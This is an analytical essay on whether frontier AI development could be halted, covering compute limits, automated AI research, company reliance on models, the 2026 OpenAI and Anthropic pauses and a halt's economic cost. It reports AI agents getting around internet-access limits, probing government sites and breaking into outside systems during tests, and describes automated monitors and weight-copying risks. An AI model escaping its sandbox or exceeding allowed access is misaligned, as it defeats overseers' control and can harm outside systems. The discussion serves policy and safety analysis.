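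The value of 60 is probably too high to plan around, though it can't be ruled out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects estimates ranging from 1.5 to 10 a year, and treats them as uncertain because companies no longer publish how much compute they use to train their models. The lowest estimate is for small training runs, and the same study found a gain of 2.5 for runs at the frontier. A secret project would probably work at a small scale, so the lower rate might apply to it better. At *g* = 1.5, it would need 5.7 years with 10% of the compute and 11.4 years with 1%.

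Finding more of the hidden chips adds little time to a halt. If inspectors found 90% of a project's chips, cutting its share from 10% to 1%, the halt would last 2.2 years longer at *g* = 2.8 but less than seven months longer at *g* = 60. If the project's chips doubled every year while *g* was 2.8, the times in the first row would fall to 1.3 and 2.7 years.

The 16-chip allowance looks safer by this measure. Sixteen chips are 0.16% of a 10,000-chip run. With identical chips and equal training time, someone with 16 chips would need 6.2 years to catch up at *g* = 2.8, 3.6 years at *g* = 6 and 1.6 years at *g* = 60.

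The formula also leaves out sudden breakthroughs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could shorten a halt by years with little warning. But the formula also assumes that the secret project benefits from every improvement as soon as anyone makes it, which would be unlikely if researchers stopped publishing.

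### Would research slow down during a halt?

The most important assumption is that *g* stays constant. Carlsmith expects progress in algorithms to slow during a pause if fewer people work on AI capabilities and they have less compute for experiments. The estimates of *g* come from a period when companies were adding staff and compute quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and that the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold.

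An equation in the supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper gives a rough idea of how much difference this could make. In it, the rate at which software improves depends on *E*, the research effort, and *A*, the efficiency that researchers have already achieved:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find. The historical estimates they use for β average very close to 1. At that value, constant research effort adds about the same absolute amount of efficiency each month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a tenfold improvement takes nine times as long, or about 3.4 years, and a hundredfold improvement takes 99 times as long, or about 37 years.

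So even a halt that only kept research effort from growing might delay a project with 1% of the necessary compute by decades, compared with 2.6 years if *g* stayed at 6. The 37-year figure is unreliable because the estimates of β are so rough, and a government could not count on finding every hidden project that was adding researchers. Still, the calculation shows why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. The fewer researchers there are working on better algorithms, the longer the cap on compute remains useful.

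Research is much harder to restrict than chips, however. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about what a government could achieve at home, since governments already ban some kinds of biological and chemical research. He is much less optimistic about detecting secret research in other countries. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty banning such weapons, and the treaty included no effective way to detect it. Carlsmith says the surveillance needed to confidently rule out illicit AI research would be much more frightening than the monitoring needed for chips. If countries can't check one another's research, each may assume the others are continuing and do the same.

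### When a model can do AI research

The research restrictions limit what people do, so they would be much less effective if AI systems could do the research. A company could then replace the researchers whom inspectors were watching. Inspectors could still interview the engineers who ran the systems, but a small group of them might be able to do work that once required a large research department.

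Automated research would also change the equation above. Chan and colleagues assume that once AI systems can do all the research, research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, because better software allows a company to run more or better AI researchers. With their average estimates, each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes the same 4.5 months, efficiency would improve tenfold in about 11 months and a hundredfold in about 16.

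| Research effort | Time to tenfold improvement (*s* = 10%) | Time to hundredfold improvement (*s* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 3.4 years | 37 years |
| Continues to grow so that *g* stays at 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Fully automated and unrestricted | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |

The last row would apply if governments stopped large training runs but let companies keep using research-capable models in their data centres. It leaves out limits on compute and data, which could make progress much slower, and assumes that the secret project learns about the improvements. Still, the table suggests that a cap on training would be much less useful if companies could keep running automated researchers during the halt.

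Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training. A limit on training is much easier to enforce, because inspectors can look for the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a frontier training run uses, often for months, and ignore smaller groups. A limit on inference would have to cover smaller groups too. Scher and colleagues would allow anyone to keep 16 chips. It could be years before that many chips could train a frontier model, but they could probably run an existing one immediately.

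Under the original agreement, inspectors only need to establish that chips are not carrying out forbidden training. If a research-capable model existed, they would also need to know what people were using the chips for. According to Barnett, inspectors could either detect forbidden work, such as AI research or biological weapons development, or verify that the chips were running only approved models. Either method would involve looking more closely at ordinary customers' use of AI, because the same chips might be writing emails for a bank or helping a hospital. Governments would also have to monitor even small clusters.

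A small number of chips might do a lot of research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that future systems match the best human researchers and cost about as much to run as current models.

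On the same assumptions, someone with one ten-thousandth of OpenAI's inference compute could run the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, or between 200 and 20,000 given the uncertainty. Frontier companies employ thousands. A secret project might progress more slowly than one of these companies, because 2,000 copies of the same model may have similar ideas and would still need to test them. But inspectors who overlooked a tiny share of the world's compute could miss a substantial research effort.

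A government might order the company to delete the model instead, but nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone, even if the company has complied. Barnett thinks that if such a model is created, governments should at least monitor the developer's inference and check that nobody is taking the weights elsewhere. Even that could fail if someone copied the weights before the monitoring began. Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, therefore want a halt before anyone trains a model that can substantially automate AI research.

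### Switching off the automated researchers

The best objection to the claim that automation weakens human leverage over AI development is that automated researchers need chips. A human researcher can keep thinking about algorithms at home after the government closes the laboratory, but an AI researcher can't do anything without a computer. If AI companies replace their staff with AI systems, their research becomes more dependent on the input governments control best. A government could stop this research by switching off the data centres, which may be easier than watching thousands of people.

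The objection is stronger because researchers have to test ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Studies of Chinese companies and of OLMo 3, a family of open models, found similar proportions. A secret project might be able to run thousands of AI researchers on a small number of chips, but it would not have enough chips to test most of their ideas. Carlsmith agrees that the need for compute in experiments currently helps quite a bit with restricting research.

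Switching off a known data centre would stop the research there, but it would also stop the centre's other work unless the operator could separate the two. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments work with data centre operators on ways to pause only AI research. This may be feasible for a company that cooperates, but a government would still have to find any copies of the model running elsewhere. The objection is therefore strongest where governments already know where nearly all the chips are.

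Whether a small secret project could make progress without large experiments depends on how well more thinking can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this as an elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, additional researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, and if it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress, however many researchers there are. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the companies changed their mix of researchers and compute as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

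Their simplest model gave σ = 2.58, which implies that researchers can replace compute quite easily. Their other model assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, so each experiment needs more compute as models grow. It gave σ = −0.10, which is impossible in their economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would achieve nothing. The data therefore support opposite conclusions depending on which kind of experiment researchers need.

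The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used one-third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They call this their coarsest estimate and warn that the result for large experiments could be badly wrong if the proportion changed over time. The later figure of 90% for experiments implies that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on research as on final training runs in 2024. The two figures may count different activities as research, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on both results. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the earlier findings as inconclusive.

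Other recent work hasn't settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow AI progress, but its model leaves this out. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence for such a slowdown mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a very large model, yet researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. AI researchers might get better at such predictions, run experiments with less compute, or find improvements that don't need experiments.

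A shortage of compute might also matter less to a secret project than to a leading company. The company may have to test an idea on thousands of chips to learn whether it will work in a 100,000-chip training run. A secret project that planned to train on 500 chips would only need to know what worked at that scale, so its researchers could probably learn more from small experiments. They would still have to find much more efficient algorithms to produce a dangerous model with so few chips.

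Current evidence somewhat favours the objection. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that progress could accelerate without growth in compute or human staff only if each one-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for recent models was about 9%. If that is right, governments could gradually slow progress in algorithms by stopping the supply of chips and researchers from growing, even if companies could still use their current models. However, the 9% figure has been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

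AI companies could provide much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on experiments, on staff and on running AI systems that do research. The researchers found no public data on that last kind of spending.

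## Dependence of AI companies on their own systems

An AI company can locate its own chips without inspectors, and its managers can shut down the automated researchers running on them whenever they choose. A shutdown becomes more disruptive as the company hands more of its work to these systems, because much of its engineering, testing and security would stop too. Automation also lets the company continue with the cooperation of fewer employees. Both effects should make a company less able to stop, but OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026, when their models were already doing a large part of it.

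### What the models do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 warning about AI systems that build their successors, is the most detailed account a company has given of its own automation. Like Fist and Khan, it separates engineering from research. Models took over engineering tasks first. Until 2023 Anthropic's staff wrote their code by hand, and for the next two years they copied short pieces from chatbots. Agents then began to edit whole files, and now they run code and hand hours of work to other agents.

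Some of this work would probably never have happened without the models. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

Claude is also good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training runs would not speed up this much.

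Choosing what to work on is harder for the models. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

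Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as capable, but *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside confirmation. It draws on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and concludes from private conversations that AI companies really were using models heavily in their own work. One company employee had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. Toner, Beers and colleagues also expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even if the companies dislike some of the effects.

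### How companies measure it

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure covers lines that engineers added to production code and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have also said 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. In January a spokesperson gave a company-wide range of 70% to 90%, according to Fortune (2026). These figures differ partly because they were counted in different ways, so the differences between them do not necessarily show a trend.

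Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2025 that AI accounted for well over 30% of new code at Google, counting AI suggestions that engineers accepted. Microsoft gave a figure of about 30% that month. Both figures are old, and accepting a suggestion is different from giving an agent a whole task.

Output per person is a better guide to how much a company would lose without its models than the share of code they write, since people could write some of that code themselves, only more slowly. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would with no AI, and the median answer was about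 four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

In September Anthropic published an index meant to cover research as well as code. It uses a scale by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

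By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic had its own models rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records. The records may miss work that people discuss in person, and the models may rate other models' work too generously. Still, so large a rise in six months is probably not due to rating errors alone.

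Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. This figure measures how widely Anthropic uses agents, but some of them may be duplicating work or producing nothing useful.

### What a company would lose by switching them off

If AI multiplies a team's output by *u*, taking the AI away removes a fraction 1 − 1/*u* of that output. At *u* = 4, the median answer in Anthropic's survey, a team would lose about a week and a half of work during a two-week ban on models. At *u* = 1.3, it would lose about three days.

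The loss to the whole company would usually be smaller than the loss on the tasks that AI does best. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not become faster limit its overall speed. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *k*, the overall gain is:

*u* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Suppose AI made 80% of a company's work eight times faster and left the rest unchanged. The company would work only about 3.3 times as fast overall, because the unchanged work would limit its speed. A ban on using the AI would then cut its output by 70%. Anthropic has already met this limit, since its agents now produce code faster than people can review it.

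A company could reduce the loss by going back to an older model, which Amodei's proposed speed limit would allow. But older models may be much worse at the hardest tasks. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, so an engineer using a model from the previous November would succeed about a quarter of the time. This comparison is rough because a Claude model judges success and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

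The longer a company relies on its models, the harder it may be to manage without them. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months. If the models stopped, such employees would have to maintain a much larger body of code that they had directed but not written. The code is readable, which would help, and many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as code written by people, though not all agree.

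A halt to training alone would cause none of these losses, because staff could keep using the current models. Dependence therefore matters mainly when a halt covers internal use. A company would need to halt internal use if it discovered that its best model was acting against instructions, or wanted to stop a model that could do AI research from finding better algorithms.

### Safety work that also needs models

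Some of the work a company would most want to continue during a halt, such as monitoring its AI agents, also depends on AI. An automated monitor checks every action by Anthropic's internal agents, usually within seconds. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another automated system reviews what agents have already done and sends about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of those transcripts reach a person.

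People couldn't take over this job at the same scale. If a person needed ten minutes for each transcript, checking 100,000 a week would occupy more than 400 full-time staff. They would also be too slow to block an action before it happened.

OpenAI is also becoming more dependent on its own systems. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that monitor a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. It expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

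If a company shut down everything, it would not need the monitors, because there would be no agents to watch. Partial halts are harder because a rule against using any advanced model would also remove the tools engineers use to find security flaws, while a rule that exempted safety work would leave many models running for inspectors to check.

The exempt safety work might use a small share of a company's research compute. Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety. For research that AI systems carried out themselves, the share was 12%. Reuters reports that Anthropic classified work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, so the true shares may be higher. On these figures, a company could in principle stop most of its research computing and keep its safety work, if someone could check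 which work counted as safety.

### Employees as a check

Refusals and resignations restrain managers only while the company still needs the employees concerned.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how strong this power could be. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The company could not have continued if nearly all its staff had left, so the board had to give way. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and most of the board stepped down.

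In this case, employees used their power to reverse a decision by OpenAI's board, which had a formal duty to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. They did not use it to restrain AI development. A board that ordered a long halt today might face the same revolt, especially if employees expected the halt to reduce the value of their shares. Automation would make it easier for a board to impose a halt over staff objections, and for managers to refuse one.

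In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), of the research group Forethought, argue that anyone trying to seize power has so far needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that do the same work could remove this check, particularly if their makers trained them to obey one leader or a small group. The argument is about coups, but it also applies to AI companies, where managers could continue a dangerous project by using AI systems in place of researchers who refused to work on it.

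Suppose 1,000 people are qualified to do a company's research and the company needs 800 of them. If more than 200 refuse, the research slows or stops. If AI systems do so much of the work that the company needs only 50 people, more than 950 would have to refuse to have the same effect, because 50 enthusiasts could keep the project going.

Automation could also increase the power of the few people a company still needs. Anthropic notes that if staff spend most of their time choosing directions while Claude does the rest, each of them steers far more work than before. A walkout by 50 people who direct thousands of agents could therefore do as much damage as a much larger walkout in 2023. Their power would depend on how easily the company could replace them. The best researchers probably remain hard to replace because Claude rarely improves on a good researcher's decisions, and they would lose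 this power only if AI learned to choose directions well.

In 2026 employees mostly spoke out, as in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, without threatening to stop work. Jacob Coxon went further, resigning from Anthropic and accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). He warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended (alignment science), then echoed the warning, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

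Within days, Amodei published his call to slow down, and Altman and Musk expressed support. It is hard to say how much Coxon's resignation contributed, because the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed many people. But his influence came from what he told the public, since Anthropic could carry on without him.

Employees can warn the public only about what they see. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer results that people can read and to leave less time to review them. An employee who sees only a few of the 50 transcripts that reach people each week has much less to report than one who ran the experiments. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could replace some of this lost knowledge if they can follow the work themselves.

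AI systems might refuse to take part in dangerous work. Anthropic mentions the possibility that future models could be wise enough to halt development when they can't solve a safety problem. Such a refusal would be a weaker check than a human one if managers could retrain the model until it complied.

### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are the best available test of whether a highly automated company can still stop. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause announced in August as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company's reasons for stopping again in September. For Anthropic, the main sources are its own post of 31 August and the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

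| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | The Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning for the newest models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and tests, other research, customer products | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
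| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got around limits on internet access | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers | 11 days by OpenAI's count |
| Anthropic, July and August | Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests | Outside cybersecurity tests; the riskier reinforcement learning environments | Other training and customer products | Several weeks |

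Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. Models often use computers and write programs at this stage, so they have more chances to cause harm than during pretraining.

In July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work to decide what could restart. It moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems first. In August, many Astra projects remained on hold because they did not yet meet the new rules.

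OpenAI says the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but has not published figures for the delay. Experts told Forlini that the compute for investigating the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is little for a company of this size. The delay to research may have cost much more.

OpenAI's procedure for quickly stopping a run failed in September, in its first publicly reported test. Under the rules that the company announced in August, staff who couldn't show within 30 minutes that an alert was false were supposed to pause the activity. On 20 September the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued, and staff were confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours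 after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

The company then widened the halt to its most capable models. It told the press that it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It did not restart the run that had caused the problem.

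Eleven days have passed since the incident on 20 September. Condon dates the decision to stop the wider work to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents. That would make the wider pause only six days long.

AI also helped to end the pause. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. Engineers fixed these flaws before training resumed. A complete ban on agents would have prevented this testing, although human security staff would have found some of the same flaws eventually.

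Outsiders had little say in whether the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

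Anthropic's pause was narrower. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, the company disclosed three cases in which its models had reached outside systems. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. It also paused non-essential training and the riskier environments. Moving the engineers was a sacrifice, but it also shows how a company can use its staff productively during a halt.

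### What the pauses prove

One reason for optimism is that neither dependence nor competition prevented these companies from pausing when they had already automated much of their work. Anthropic has since postponed pretraining its next model by about two months, longer than any of the summer pauses.

On a less favourable reading, the companies stopped only the work they could most easily do without for a while. Customers could still use the products, so most of the companies' income was safe. Researchers could prepare the next experiments while the computers were idle, and smaller projects continued. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe enough to restart.

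The pauses are good evidence that managers can stop selected training for a few weeks, but they provide little evidence about a halt that lasted six months or barred staff from using any strong model. The September pause came closest to such a halt, but it ended within 11 days and covered only the most capable models. A company could provide more evidence by asking some of its teams to work without AI for a week and publishing how much they got done.

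Longer pauses depend on what the companies are willing to lose, and their safety commitments have weakened. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. A new version without that commitment took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In 2025, as Rodriguez notes, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

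These changes didn't prevent the summer pauses. Anthropic paused some work about five months after dropping its general pledge. OpenAI still had a rule, according to Forlini, that committed it to pause development if a model reached its "Critical" level of risk. Astra's hacking ability was one reason for the August pause. Specific rules like this may be more useful than a general promise because staff can point to a threshold that the model has crossed, but a company can rewrite its own rules.

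Anthropic reasons that a company that stops alone only changes who leads. In June it said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It also described a pause by one company as "achievable immediately". If that is true, competition is still a larger obstacle to stopping than Anthropic's dependence on Claude.

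## Dependence of the economy and the political cost of a halt

The economy's dependence on AI makes a halt difficult, as does competition from rivals. Most of the money behind AI development belongs to people outside the companies, such as shareholders, lenders, chipmakers and builders, and many customers have organised their work around AI. All of them would lose something in a long halt, and the government that ordered it would have to defend their losses to voters. It would face this problem even if AI companies could manage well without their own models.

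### How dependence builds up

The best-known example comes from energy policy. In his 1999 doctoral thesis at Tufts University, Gregory Unruh coined the term "carbon lock-in" for the way industrial economies keep burning fossil fuels even when cleaner alternatives exist and would pay for themselves. Fossil fuel technology becomes cheaper as it spreads, so more people buy it. Other industries grow up around it, as refineries, garages and road builders did around the car. Governments regulate the system and acquire an interest in keeping it running. Then people rearrange their lives, for instance by moving to suburbs they can reach only by car. Pollution can continue even if nobody wants it, because each group would lose something by changing first.

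AI has moved quickly through the early part of this process. The price of processing text with AI fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, according to Morningstar data in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A US executive order has helped by easing federal permits for data centres. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Most firms had still not adopted it, which suggests that most of the dependence is yet to come. Barnett expects dependence to grow as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, including as a companion for lonely people. He classes it as difficult to reverse, one step below losses he considers almost impossible to undo.

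Halting AI development differs from ending fossil fuel use because a halt is mainly meant to prevent harm from models that don't exist yet. Burning fuel already causes harm, so ending emissions means closing power stations and replacing them. Under a halt, a bank that uses Claude to write software could keep using it without needing a substitute. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, whereas a coal plant can run for forty, so a mistaken investment in chips affects later decisions for less time.

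In another respect, AI companies depend more on continued development than energy companies do, because a power station can earn money for decades without anyone building a better one. Anthropic told investors that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so it needs a steady supply of new models to maintain its income, and a halt would stop that supply.

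### Investment that assumes progress

In July 2026 Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI and that a record one-third of American wealth was invested in the same shares. On those figures, a 30% fall in AI-related shares would reduce the country's wealth by about a tenth. Such estimates depend heavily on which companies one counts as AI companies. Google and Meta have huge advertising businesses, so a halt would hurt them much less than it would hurt Anthropic, which gets nearly all its revenue from AI.

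Spending on data centres is growing too. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan capital spending of $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025, according to a total Tom's Hardware compiled after their first-quarter results (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Much of the money is for data centres and the chips inside them.

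Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, shows in more detail how a company commits itself to growth. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Since late 2025 it has committed to paying at least $417 billion to use chips and servers. Yeni Şafak calculates that this equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of the first half of 2026. At the pace of the third quarter, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, it equals a little over six years.

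One of these contracts, with Elon Musk's AI business SpaceXAI, will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, more than half of what Anthropic earned per month in the third quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the capacity should be ready in December. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company owes most of its compute payments whatever happens to sales, but its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic warned that slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

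The company does have large reserves. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $131 billion before the share sale, which raised about $79 billion more. Together these would cover roughly half of the $417 billion, so Anthropic could probably survive a halt of a year or two if its existing products kept selling. Its investors might still feel cheated, because a ban on automated AI research would take away much of what they paid for. On thezvi's reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

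Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a price that valued the company at around $2 trillion. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares on offer for ordinary investors. At the offer price, members of the public might hold up to $16 billion of stock and worry about its value. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares.

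Losses could also spread between companies. Google and Amazon, for example, are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. The International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than investors expect, in which share prices fall, borrowers struggle to repay their debts and promised revenue never arrives. A halt could cause the same problems.

### What happened when investors feared a slowdown

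On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies lost $2.5 trillion. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would delay the construction of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028.

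The election probably doesn't explain the whole fall. NDTV's *'Worst Drop In 19 Months'* (2026) also mentions doubts about high share prices, investors cashing in after a rally the day before and a weak forecast from the chipmaker Qualcomm. But the pattern of losses fits the fear of slower construction. The chipmaker AMD fell 17% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 10%, while Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, lost 2.2% each.

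Investors reacted this strongly to a possible delay in building, even though it posed no immediate threat to existing products and research. In The Indian Express' *Wall Street slumps as AI stocks tumble, Nasdaq nears correction*, the analyst Melissa Brown said that the new officials were unlikely to stop the construction, but that any slowdown would cause concern because the growth of AI depended on it. A real halt might cost shareholders much more than $2.5 trillion. The public would hear about these losses the same evening but could not see a catastrophe that the halt had prevented.

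The fear faded before it could hurt Anthropic's share sale two weeks later. The company had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share, but it charged $83 and the shares opened at $111.50. Buyers knew its chief executive had called for slower development, but they may have expected any slowdown to be mild, or to apply equally to Anthropic's competitors.

### What a halt would destroy and what it would leave

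An AI company's share price reflects the profits that investors expect in future years. If governments stopped the training of more capable models, investors would expect lower profits and the price would fall, even if the company sold as much of its existing services as before. A halt would therefore destroy a great deal of paper wealth very quickly.

Unfinished data centres are harder to value. A site designed for training huge models would lose its main purpose, but its owner could use the chips to run existing models, and the profit would depend on demand. The Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan thinks even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI, provided usage kept growing at its current pace. Companies could also sell customers the compute they now use for research. Rodriguez argues that today's models could still transform science, medicine and the economy because people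 have barely begun to use them. If she is right, many of the planned data centres would find customers, though probably at lower prices than their owners expected. Chipmakers, construction firms and power companies would suffer most because they earn their money from the expansion.

Anthropic earns 80% of its revenue from recent models, but that figure could overstate what a general halt would cost the company. Customers switch to a new model because it is better than the old one. If Anthropic alone stopped releasing models, they would switch to a competitor's, and much of that revenue might disappear within a year. If every company stopped, customers would have no better model to switch to, so Anthropic would lose much less, provided the halt also covered the free models that anyone can download. These trail the best commercial models by only about four months, so rival sellers would otherwise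 catch up and undercut Anthropic.

A ban on using existing models would be far more expensive, since firms would lose tools their staff relied on, and public services might lose systems and no longer have the people to replace them. Barnett recommends allowing continued use for this reason, but governments can do so only while those models are safe enough to keep using.

Governments could also slow the rise in the cost of a halt. On 29 October progressive members of the House of Representatives introduced a resolution against rescuing AI companies if the boom collapsed, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Nobody has proposed such a rescue, but if lenders expected one, they would lend more freely, and taxpayers would share the bill for a halt. Anthropic's compute commitments would nearly double if they included contracts that it can still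 cancel and contracts that it only plans to sign, so suppliers evidently accept some cancellable terms. A regulator could ask for a clause that suspends payments during an official halt, though suppliers would charge extra for the risk.

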